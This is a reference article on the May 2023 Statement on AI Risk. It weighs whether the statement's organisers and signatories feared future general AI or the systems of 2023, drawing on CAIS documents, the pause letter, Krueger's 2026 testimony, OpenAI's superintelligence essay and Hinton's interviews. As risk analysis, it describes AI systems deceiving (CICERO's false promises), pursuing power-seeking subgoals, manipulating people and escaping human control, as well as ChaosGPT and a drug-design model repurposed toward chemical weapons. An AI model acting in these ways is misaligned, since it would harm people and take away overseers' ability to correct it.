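# The 2023 Statement on AI Risk: whether it meant future general AI or the systems of its day, and how its signatories differed

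## The statement of May 2023 and the dispute over what it was about

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence public declaration that reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. Its signatories included leading AI researchers, the heads of the companies building the most capable systems, and public figures from other fields.

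The statement's 22 words include no date and no description of the AI. So readers have disagreed about whether the signatories were warning of future machines as capable as people at almost everything, or of the chatbots and other systems already in use in spring 2023.

Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times on the day of the statement's release that more than 350 people had signed it (*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) listed them under two headings, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The first two names on its *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), as the page stood on 31 May, are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on neural networks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic come next, followed by AI professors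 such as Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, and dozens of staff from the three companies.

The second heading covers a mixed group. It includes the climate scientist Alan Robock, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, the nuclear engineer Ju Li, the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane, the law professors Laurence Tribe and Martha Minow, and more than twenty philosophers, among them David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett. It also includes infectious-disease specialists, over a dozen physicists and astronomers, and the musician Grimes. An infectious-disease specialist and the chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind could both agree to this sentence without having the same AI system in mind, or any particular system.

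The best-known absentee was Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta. Mobile World Live quoted a recent tweet in which he said that AI researchers mostly greeted "these prophecies of doom" by "face palming". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that "leaders from Meta have not signed", though a 2024 copy of the center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists one research scientist from Meta AI, along with later additions such as Bill Gates. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were also missing, although both had signed a longer and more demanding letter two months earlier.

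### The spring of 2023 and the pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, a new version of the large language model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, reported that GPT-4 earned top-level scores on the bar exam and other standardised tests but still had some of the key limitations of earlier versions.

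Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which this reference calls the pause letter. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. It also called for outside audits of safety protocols, new regulators, watermarks on synthetic content, and legal liability for harm. More than 1,000 people had signed by the end of March, and the count on the institute's page later passed 31,000. Roose noted that few of the early signatures came from the leading AI laboratories.

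Hinton left Google at the start of May. He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google" (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). He was among the first to see the CAIS sentence, according to Roose. It then reached several of the major laboratories, where some employees signed it. Also in May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden, and Altman urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate the industry.

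The pause letter committed its signatories to much more than the CAIS sentence did. It called for a pause on models stronger than GPT-4, gave the pause a length in months, and listed specific risks, from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". Signatories of the CAIS sentence accepted no threshold, deadline or policy. Altman, who had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", could sign the shorter text without settling where a pause belonged. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, suspected that this was a large part of its appeal to company leaders.

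Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, gave a different reason for the brevity. He told Roose that the short statement was meant to unite experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but might disagree about the nature of specific risks or how to prevent them. Whichever reason mattered more, CAIS chose wording that people with different fears could accept, so a signature alone is poor evidence of which fear the signatory had.

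### The vocabulary of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. A program that can only play chess is not AGI, even if it beats every grandmaster. A single system that could draft contracts, design experiments and write software, each as well as a good professional, would at least be close. It is unclear how much a system must be able to do to qualify. Roose described AGI as AI at or above human level "at a wide variety of tasks", and GPT-4, given its exam results, came much closer to meeting that description than to meeting "most or all".

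Superintelligence goes further than AGI and means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, such as a system that could do a decade of the world's medical research in a month. The idea long predates chatbots. As *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* recounts, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. People who accept this argument think the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, which is one reason the two terms get mixed up in public debate.

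Extinction means that every human dies. A pandemic that killed half the world's population would not be extinction, because about four billion people would survive. Existential risk is broader and covers the chance of either extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. If an AI system took lasting control of the world's governments but kept everyone alive, most writers on the subject would still count it as an existential disaster.

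Two further terms describe how AI might bring such things about. Misuse is harm by people who deliberately use AI as a tool, such as a terrorist group that gets a chatbot's help in making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend and can no longer correct or stop. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) summarised Bengio's thinking on both. In one of his routes to disaster, a malicious person instructs the AI. In others, nobody intends harm, but people specify a goal badly and the AI misinterprets it, or the AI works towards a reasonable goal through an intermediate aim that does too much harm. The distinction affects which systems people have reason to fear, because an AI must be quite capable before it can resist being switched off, whereas a malicious user may need only a somewhat better assistant.

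Present harms are the damage that AI was already doing in 2023, such as wrongful arrests caused by face-recognition errors. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, listed misinformation, amplified bias, plagiarism and copyright problems among the effects of language and image models. Some of these are also misuse, since a person who floods a website with machine-written propaganda is using AI to do harm. Present harms can therefore be deliberate as well as accidental, and the term "misuse" does not refer only to future dangers.

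### Three questions that people run together

People who argue over whether the statement was about future or current AI disagree about three questions: which systems the signatories feared, how soon they expected the danger, and what outcome they meant by "extinction".

The choice between AGI and the systems of 2023 leaves out a large middle ground. The next model or two after GPT-4 would be neither, and those were the systems that the pause letter would have halted. Someone can also be alarmed by what GPT-4 suggests about later systems without being afraid of GPT-4 itself. Hinton had believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more; the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, from the week after the statement, quotes him as adding, "Obviously, I no longer think that." When someone who reasons this way talks about ChatGPT as evidence of a future threat, a reader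 can easily think they mean that ChatGPT is the threat.

Timing is a separate question, though commentators often treat "future" as if it meant "distant". Meyer complained that the statement drew attention to "potential long-term risks" and away from "immediate, demonstrable" ones such as propaganda and bias. That contrast treats the kind of system and when it would arrive as one question. Yet OpenAI, in a passage that the CAIS newsletter also quotes, thought it "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and Bengio wrote in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* in October 2023 that AI with superhuman abilities could emerge "within the next few years". Both forecasts concern systems that did not exist in 2023, but neither is about the long term in any ordinary sense.

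"Extinction" has a plain meaning, but not everyone who signed necessarily had that meaning in mind. Before the statement appeared, specialists were already disagreeing about how severe an outcome their colleagues expected from AI. In a Facebook exchange preserved in *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*, LeCun maintained that neither Bengio nor Hinton gave any significant probability to AI killing everyone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who later signed the statement, answered that Bengio had written of uses of AI "catastrophic to society" and that Hinton had called the end of humanity "not inconceivable". Aaronson also granted that many risks to civilisation fall short of extinction.

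Suppose two people sign the statement. The first expects AGI within five years and fears it could literally kill everyone. The second thinks AGI is a fantasy but worries that in the next year or two a chatbot slightly better than GPT-4 will help somebody build a pathogen that kills fifty million people. To this person, "extinction" seems too strong a word, but acceptable because the cause is good. The two agree that the danger is near, but disagree about whether it lies in general AI and whether "extinction" is accurate. A newspaper that divided signatories into those worried about "long-term" and "short-term" risks would put both in the short-term group and miss these disagreements.

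### What each kind of evidence can show

CAIS's own documents are the best evidence of what it intended. The preamble refers to "advanced AI" and the press release to "advanced, future AI systems". But the signatories signed only the one-sentence statement, and signing it did not mean they shared CAIS's intention.

The best evidence of what a signatory believed is that person's own explanation, but even this can leave all three questions open. When Meyer asked McKibben why a climate campaigner had signed, McKibben recalled watching the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped that "we might actually address one of these challenges in timely fashion". This is a sincere reason for signing, but it includes no view about AGI and no date more specific than "timely". Explanations also come only from people who chose to give them or whom journalists thought worth asking, so a few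 famous signatories cannot represent the more than 350 who signed.

Surveys, unlike quotations, can show how widely opinion varies across a group, such as what share expects AGI by a certain year or how many put the chance of extinction above some figure. A survey of AI researchers in general, though, will include many who never signed the statement and will miss the philosophers and physicists who did. Researchers have interviewed signatories of the pause letter, but that letter was a different text.

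Press coverage is evidence of what the public heard, which may differ from what CAIS meant and from what the signatories believed. The coverage varied even in the first week. Roose wrote that industry leaders warned that the technology "might one day pose an existential threat". Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* said they were proclaiming that "we are facing an 'extinction crisis'", a phrase that does not appear in the statement. Someone who read only one of these articles would have pictured either a future danger or one already under way, depending on which they read.

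Signatories' later statements are easier to find but harder to use as evidence of what they meant in 2023. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose name was on the list by 31 May 2023, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). His statement is unusually clear about both the mechanism and the timing. But it records what he thought after three more years of progress in AI, and a loss of control that seemed very near in 2026 could well have been some way off when he signed.

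## What the wording and the organisers' documents show

The statement's 22 words give very little indication of which AI systems the signatories had in mind. CAIS's press release, interviews and other publications show much more clearly what the organisers meant.

### The sentence phrase by phrase

The phrase "risk of extinction" commits signatories to the most. Anyone who signs accepts that AI could lead to the death of every human, and that the chance is high enough to be worth reducing. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, an outcome so extreme would require events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent. But this strong claim about severity can go with a weak one about probability, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sign, as can someone who puts it at one in two. The phrase also doesn't cover existential catastrophes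 that people would survive.

The phrase "from AI" is much looser. "AI" on its own covers a face-recognition program, GPT-4 and a superintelligence that nobody has built. "From" covers misuse as well as loss of control. If a terrorist used a biology model to design a virus that killed everyone, most people would accept that the extinction came at least partly from AI, just as they speak of deaths from guns.

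The wording of the sentence does not rule out the AI systems of its day. Extinction would be a future event, but a warning about the future can concern something that already exists, as when an engineer warns that a bridge may collapse next winter. A signatory could have feared that GPT-4 itself would cause an extinction in 2024, though the wording does not show whether anyone did.

The statement calls for making the risk "a global priority", not "the" global priority, so a signatory can think climate change more urgent. "Mitigating" means reducing the risk, and the statement names no method for doing so. A researcher who wants to halt AI development can therefore sign alongside a chief executive who intends to continue with more safety testing. Both accept that the problem deserves attention around the world, not just inside AI companies.

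The word "alongside" in the statement's last phrase could mean that AI ranks equally with pandemics and nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed, read it the first way. The Center for AI Safety also chose the stronger meaning for its press release headline, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". "Societal-scale" is a broad category. Meyer pointed out that a risk does not have to be existential to qualify, and said he worried more about harms such as the damage social media does to social bonds and young people's mental health.

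The comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war are also weak evidence of when signatories expected the danger from AI. Nuclear war was possible on any day in 2023 and a pandemic had just killed millions, which might suggest that the danger was equally present. But governments also prepare for dangers that are years away, and a signatory who wanted them to start early could have chosen the same comparisons.

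### An invented example

Three imaginary signatories show how much disagreement the wording permits. All the numbers are made up.

Signatory A thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody will build AGI within 20 years, and a 10% chance that AGI will cause extinction if it is built. A therefore puts the risk of extinction at 9% (0.9 × 0.1). Signatory B puts the same two chances at 30% and 3%, which makes the risk 0.9% (0.3 × 0.03). Signatory C thinks extinction is impossible, because some people would survive anything AI could do, but sees a 50% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills 200 million people.

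A's estimate of the risk of extinction is ten times B's, and they could disagree about whether AGI is coming, but both can sign the statement as it stands. With about eight billion people alive, even B's 0.9% risk amounts to 72 million expected deaths (0.009 × 8 billion), which is ample reason to call it a global priority.

C expects 100 million deaths from AI (0.5 × 200 million), and by this measure is more worried about it than B is. But C puts the risk of extinction at zero, and nobody can mitigate a risk of zero. C can sign only by reading "extinction" loosely, as a dramatic word for a disaster worse than the Second World War.

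Now suppose that B does not expect AGI. B sees a 30% chance that a specialised biology model, far better than anything available in 2023, falls into the wrong hands, and a 3% chance that someone then uses it to kill everyone. The combined risk is still 0.9%, so B has just as much reason to sign, but a reader could not tell from the signature whether B was worried about AGI or the biology model.

### The preamble and the press release

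In a short preamble above the statement on its website, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) acknowledged that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were discussing many "important and urgent risks from AI". But it wrote that it could be difficult to voice concerns about "some of advanced AI's most severe risks". CAIS wanted the statement to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously.

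In game theory, common knowledge is something that everyone knows and that everyone knows everyone else knows. Suppose two researchers in the same department each fear that AI could end humanity, and each assumes the other would laugh at the idea. Both keep quiet, and each takes the other's silence as confirmation. A public list of names solves this problem. Researchers had been publishing openly on biased algorithms for years, so such a list would have been an odd way to draw attention to them.

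The preamble describes the AI only as "advanced", which is weak evidence of which systems it meant, since most people in May 2023 would have called GPT-4 advanced. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) quoted the preamble with "advanced" on the day of release, but DW quoted it without the word the same day. DW may have used an earlier version or dropped the word.

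The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was much plainer in its press release, where it described the danger as extinction caused by "advanced, future AI systems" and presented the coalition's support as grounds for ranking this danger among the world's gravest problems. CAIS said that addressing the harms people already felt was crucial, and then asked for the foresight to anticipate the risks of "more advanced AI systems". Hendrycks drew the same contrast between "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" and the possibility that "future AIs could pose a threat to human existence".

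Hendrycks's comparisons fit this, since both describe a time before the danger had arrived. He wanted people to have the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before anyone had built an atomic bomb. He recalled that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and said it was "not too early" to put guardrails in place.

The press release is the strongest evidence in CAIS's documents that the organisers meant future systems. It is weak evidence of what the signatories meant, because those listed that day had signed before CAIS issued it. CAIS also did not specify how far in the future, or how advanced, the systems would have to be. It did not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the next model after GPT-4 would have been both "future" and "more advanced".

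The two sides of Hendrycks's contrast also overlap. He counted malicious use as an immediate risk, but he told CBS News that societal-scale risk could come from a terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon, which is malicious use. He also counted disempowerment as immediate, though it is hard to imagine a more complete disempowerment than losing control over humanity's future. He presumably thought that the same kind of harm could be limited when the AI is weak and fatal when it is strong. A criminal might use a chatbot to write scam emails or its successor to design a virus. Both would be malicious use, but only the virus could threaten everyone.

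### The newsletter

A week after the statement's release, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) repeated the phrase "advanced, future AI systems" in its newsletter. It also named misinformation, arbitrary bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation as risks besides extinction, and argued that these risks shared some solutions. One was a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's social effects, to make developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause. This would apply both to a company whose model infringed copyright and to one whose model helped somebody make a chemical weapon. CAIS cared about present harms, but it listed them as additions to the statement's subject.

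Elsewhere in the same issue, CAIS came closer to discussing AGI. As a sign that policymakers were paying attention, it cited a White House research plan that called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". It also discussed at length when AI would reach human level, estimating that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that rate, a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 years, or roughly 10<sup>9</sup> seconds. By CAIS's figures, Google had used about as many to train PaLM, its largest language model. CAIS conceded that matching the brain's computing power would not guarantee any new abilities. But it added that AI was already speeding up AI research, and cited David Chalmers's argument that a human-level AI able to build a better one could quickly lead to AI far more capable than people.

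A subscriber who read the whole issue could reasonably conclude that CAIS saw extinction and human-level AI as closely related topics. But the item on human-level AI was separate, and it did not say that the statement was about AGI.

### Why Hendrycks wanted a single sentence

Hendrycks's interview with Roose helps to explain why CAIS left so much out of the statement. He hoped to unite experts who disagreed about specific risks, and he thought that pushing "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. Meyer reports that Hendrycks told Fortune that in longer statements the core message can get lost and "people might object to small details".

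So CAIS left AGI out of the statement deliberately. A specialist in infectious disease who feared engineered viruses might well have declined to sign a statement about "extinction from AGI", and CAIS would have lost people who feared losing control of AI if it had written "extinction from AI-designed pathogens".

Hendrycks expected the signatories to have drastic risks in mind. He told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private, and that it was a misconception that there were only "a handful of doomers". "Doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in disaster for humanity, and people rarely use it for someone worried about lesser harms such as plagiarism.

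### Hendrycks's thread and email

When the statement was released, Hendrycks posted a Twitter thread that listed systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation as important and urgent risks besides extinction. He wrote that societies could manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" In Popular Science, he replied to critics who thought that talk of extinction distracted from present harms, saying that it would be reckless to ignore those harms and just as reckless to prioritise them exclusively. These remarks suggest that Hendrycks took present harms seriously but did not intend the statement as a warning about bias or misinformation, since he would not have needed to add "yes/and" if it had already covered them.

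CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* quoted an email in which Hendrycks wrote that there were "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI". For example, malicious people could use AI to design bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, or deliberately release an AI that tries to harm humanity. He thought such an AI could be a significant risk to society as a whole if it was "intelligent or capable enough".

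In the remaining pathway, which does not require anyone to intend harm, companies automate more and more of the economy and hand control to AI because their competitors do. People come to rely on AI to cope with a world that moves too fast for them, until they can no longer switch the systems off and humanity loses control over its own future. CBS News presented this pathway as a longer-term risk.

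Hendrycks does not name AGI in any of the three pathways. The bioweapon needs only an AI that is very good at biology. The gradual loss of control needs AI that can do a large part of the world's work, which is close to AGI in its effects, though thousands of specialised systems could do that work between them. The released AI is the hardest to classify, because the answer depends on what "capable enough" means. Hendrycks was also describing "societal-scale" risks here, not strictly extinction, and humanity could lose control of its future and still survive.

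In a televised interview, Hendrycks tied extinction more directly to the systems that companies were building. He said in Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event* that AI could pose that risk partly because of an arms race in which "we're building increasingly powerful technologies" without knowing how to control or understand them completely. On this account, the danger would come from continuing the development already under way, and Hendrycks did not name AGI as the point where it would begin.

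### Which of CAIS's risks need AGI

CAIS also had a list of eight risks on its website when the statement came out, and other sites reposted it as *8 Examples of AI Risk*. The first two are weaponisation and misinformation. The third is proxy gaming, in which an AI pursues a flawed measure of what people want, as when a social media algorithm maximises viewing time and ends up promoting outrage. Enfeeblement means people hand so many tasks to machines that they can no longer run their own affairs. Value lock-in means a small group uses powerful AI to make its rule permanent. The last three are unexpected goals emerging in AI systems, deception by AI, and AI that seeks power.

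In June 2023 three of the centre's researchers, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, published a much fuller treatment, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. It sorted the dangers into malicious use, an AI race between companies or countries, accidents within organisations, and rogue AIs. It defined only the last by the AI's intelligence, as "the problem of controlling a technology more intelligent than we are". A country can start a war with automated weapons, or a laboratory can let a dangerous model leak, without anyone having built AGI.

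The researchers wrote that they considered both "present-day AIs" and AIs "likely to exist in the near future", and that existing systems were not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk in the paper. They used the word "catastrophic" for extinction, for a permanent dystopia, which they also classed as an existential risk, and for events from which humanity would recover.

Bioterrorism is the clearest case of a grave danger that does not require AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues cited an estimate that 30,000 people had the talent, training and technology to create new pathogens, and noted that the cost of gene synthesis, which makes DNA to order, was halving about every 15 months. They treated the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people who could make one, and argued that AI assistants could raise that number by orders of magnitude. If an assistant raised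 it from 30,000 to three million, for example, the chance would rise a hundredfold. Such an assistant would have to be excellent at biology but would not need any ability in unrelated work, such as law or running a company.

Their other example involved an even narrower system, an AI that designed medicines and was neither a chatbot nor a general intelligence. In 2022 researchers altered it to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.

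Hendrycks and colleagues called engineered pandemics a possible existential threat, but in their discussion of bioterrorism they did not explain how billions of deaths would lead to everyone's death. They wrote of a pandemic that might kill "millions, perhaps billions", and put the Black Death's toll at the equivalent of four billion deaths today, which is still far short of extinction. In Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, a professor of AI raised a similar objection to the earlier web list. The professor could see how weaponisation might lead to extinction but not how the other seven risks would, and thought that even on weaponisation CAIS should say more about what it meant.

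The table sorts the risks by whether they need AGI, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) did not do. The last column is a judgement about what each risk would require. Several of the existing examples come from *AI Risk*, a later CAIS web page that summarises the overview paper.

| Risk | Existing example that CAIS gave | Would it need AGI to threaten everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | The altered drug-design system of 2022 | No, though killing everyone is far harder than killing millions |
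| Misinformation | Deepfakes and AI-written propaganda | No, but it has no direct route to extinction |
| Automated warfare | The Kargu 2 drone, which reportedly selected targets by itself in Libya in 2020 | No, if AI set off a nuclear war; survivors are still likely |
| Deliberately released rogue AI | ChaosGPT, an agent that a developer built on GPT-4 and told to destroy humanity | Probably, unless it had help from people or access to weapons |
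| Proxy gaming | Social media algorithms that maximise engagement | Probably, since a flawed goal does limited damage in a weak system |
| Enfeeblement | Chatbots that take over some human work | Not a single AGI, but AI that can do most of the work society relies on |
| Value lock-in | AI surveillance | No, but oppression is not extinction |
| Deception and power-seeking | Meta's CICERO, which made false promises in the board game Diplomacy | Yes, or something close to it |

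CAIS's examples from existing systems were mostly minor. ChaosGPT looked up nuclear weapons and wrote tweets, but CAIS noted that it "lacked the ability to execute its goals". CICERO betrayed its allies in a game. CAIS used these cases as early signs of what stronger systems might do, though a casual reader could mistake them for the danger itself. Some of the eight risks CAIS listed were also further off than others. DailyAI, a news site that reviewed the list, described enfeeblement as "not an imminent risk".

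The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) came closest to warning about the systems of 2023 when it wrote about pathogens. In *AI Safety Newsletter #11*, which introduced the overview paper, it said that ChatGPT could "already provide detailed instructions" for creating a pathogen that could lead to a pandemic. It then mentioned ChaosGPT and added that neither threat had caused any harm so far. Instructions are only part of what a bioterrorist needs, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected future versions to be more helpful, once AI could work out techniques that nobody had put on the internet. Even so, this risk doesn't sharply separate current from future AI, because it would grow gradually as ChatGPT improved.

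### David Krueger's account of the origin

CAIS credits the idea of a single-sentence statement to David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who thought that one sentence would draw a broader consensus than a longer letter.

Krueger gave his own account to a committee of Canada's House of Commons on 2 February 2026, according to the official transcript, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026). In his opening remarks, in *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, he said that he learned about deep learning from Hinton's online lectures in 2012 and realised that it might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. He was already worried that such AI could cause human extinction. When he entered the field, he hoped to hear good reasons not to worry, but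 he found that almost nobody was thinking about the problem and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. In 2023, he said, "I initiated a statement", and he then paraphrased it.

Krueger also explained how he thought extinction would come about. Developers can only approximately give an AI the goals they want. A superintelligent system with slightly wrong goals might then take the resources people need to survive and use them for its own ends. This scenario is purely one of loss of control, and it involves a kind of AI that did not exist in 2023.

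If the account is accurate, the statement began with a fear of superintelligence. The account fits the evidence from 2023 in one respect, since Krueger's description of a taboo matches the preamble and Hendrycks's talk of a "coming-out". But Krueger gave it two years and eight months after the statement, to legislators whom he was urging to help slow or pause AI development. His forecast that superintelligence was about five years away also dates from 2026. He did not explicitly tell the committee that he proposed the statement because of superintelligence. He described a long-standing worry and then the statement, leaving listeners to connect the two. That connection is natural, but the text does not mention superintelligence, and someone who wanted the broadest possible consensus would have had good reason to leave it out.

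Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, went further at the same hearing. He described AI that improves itself until its developers can no longer understand or control it, and told the committee that this was why "all of those eminent researchers and company heads" had signed. Aguirre was speaking for hundreds of other people while arguing for a ban on superintelligence. When Bill McKibben explained to Fortune in 2023 why he had signed, he cited the world's failure to heed climate warnings and did not mention such AI.

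### What "future" covered

The evidence that the organisers meant future systems is strong. CAIS used the word "future" in the press release and again a week later, Hendrycks contrasted "future AIs" with "immediate" risks, and his comparison with the atomic bomb makes sense only if nobody had yet built the dangerous systems. The main evidence against this reading is the remark about ChatGPT and pathogens, which CAIS made a few weeks after the statement while introducing a paper on many kinds of catastrophe.

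There is much less support for the view that "future" meant only AGI. Krueger's account supports it, and the newsletter's item on human-level AI does so less directly. But the first pathway in Hendrycks's email was a bioweapon, which an AI well short of AGI could help make, and only one of the overview paper's four categories depends on AI more intelligent than people. CAIS seems to have meant any system more capable than those of 2023 and powerful enough to do the damage. The capability needed depends on the pathway. A system a generation or two after GPT-4 might be able to help somebody make a pathogen, while an AI that could hold on to power against human resistance would probably have to be an AGI or very near it.

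## Signatories who warned of systems more capable than those of 2023

CAIS could not speak for what signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman meant by signing the statement. Several of the best-known signatories described their fears at length between May and August 2023, in essays, interviews and testimony to the US Senate. They all feared systems that nobody had yet built, but they agreed much less about how capable those systems would have to be to be dangerous, how soon they would arrive and what people should do in the meantime.

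### OpenAI's line between ordinary AI and superintelligence

Eight days before the statement came out, three of OpenAI's founders, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short essay about AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most fields and carry out as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations. Such a company can employ hundreds of thousands of people, so they had in mind something closer to a whole workforce than to a better ChatGPT.

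They proposed to treat these systems quite differently from existing ones. An international authority, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, would inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It could also require audits and restrict how developers deployed the results. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects could carry on without licences or audits. They acknowledged that existing AI had risks, but wrote that the level of those risks felt "commensurate with other Internet technologies". They also warned that applying similar standards to weaker systems could "water down the focus" on the dangerous ones.

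OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 and had an obvious interest in telling governments that the model needed no licence, which is a reason not to rely on this essay alone. But Hinton, who had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, also saw the danger in systems smarter than the existing ones.

OpenAI's founders were vague about how a disaster would happen. They mentioned "the possibility of existential risk" and compared AI to nuclear energy and synthetic biology, both of which can do harm by accident or on purpose. Their only hint was calling how to make a superintelligence safe "an open research question", which suggests they expected trouble even if the people in charge meant well.

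Two of the three, Altman and Sutskever, were on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories by 31 May, along with three colleagues thanked in the essay for their help, Miles Brundage, Jade Leung and John Schulman. Brockman was not among the several hundred names the page displayed that day. The essay is good evidence of what Altman and Sutskever feared just before they signed, though they didn't write it to explain their signatures.

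### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton's fear came from comparing computers with brains. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), an interview of 9 May, he said he had assumed for about 50 years that computers would learn better as engineers made them more like brains. Then he found that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why his jokes were funny, which he had been using as a test of whether a program understood anything.

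He was also struck by how much knowledge chatbots held for their size. By his figures, a system like ChatGPT had about a trillion connection strengths, the adjustable numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain. Yet ChatGPT had thousands of times more basic common-sense knowledge than any person. He reasoned that it probably had a better way of learning, because it fit that much more knowledge into a hundredth of the storage.

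Computers' ability to copy what they learn finally convinced Hinton, only a couple of months before the interview. If a company runs one model on 10,000 computers and trains each copy on a different part of the internet, the copies can pool the changes to their connection strengths because they are identical. Every copy then has what all 10,000 learned. A teacher has to use sentences to pass knowledge to a pupil. Hinton estimated that sentences carry hundreds of bits a second, while the machines can exchange trillions.

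In this argument, the chatbots of 2023 are evidence of what digital systems can become, and the argument does not depend on whether those chatbots were dangerous. Hinton told the BBC that chatbots were "not more intelligent than us, as far as I can tell", but that they "soon may be" (BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*). He thought GPT-4 knew far more than any person but reasoned less well.

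Hinton could also sound more alarmed about existing systems. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes him saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would be more intelligent than people, and "they're very close to it now".

His estimates of the time left varied between interviews. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he had cut his old estimate to a tentative 5 to 20 years. When Hern (2023) asked him about this, he would not rule out either a year or two or a century. Three days before the statement's release, Musto (2023) quoted him telling NPR of a "serious danger that we'll get things smarter than us fairly soon". On PBS he compared predicting AI to looking into fog, with a wall "at about five years", which was a remark about how far ahead anyone can see, not a forecast that machines would take over in 2028.

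Hinton's usual account of how AI could cause disaster begins with subgoals, the intermediate aims that an AI sets itself to achieve what people have asked for. In what he described to the BBC as a nightmare scenario, somebody like Vladimir Putin gives robots the ability to create their own subgoals, and they eventually arrive at "I need to get more power". Power helps with almost any task, so an AI could come to seek it without anyone intending it to. The AI would not need a robot body, since it might manipulate people into acting for it. Hinton raised this danger in a talk that month, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

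The Putin example begins with misuse by a bad actor, but it becomes a catastrophe because the machines acquire aims that even Putin did not choose. Hern got the impression from his interview that people could sleepwalk into the threat without anyone acting maliciously.

Hinton seems to have meant "extinction" literally. Goodyear's *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"* quotes him as calling it conceivable that an advanced intelligence could take over, and adding, "It would mean the end of people." But he told PBS that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence" and that there might be no people left in a few hundred years. So he could expect the dangerous systems within 20 years and still think that extinction might be centuries away, which is another reason to be careful with the word "long-term".

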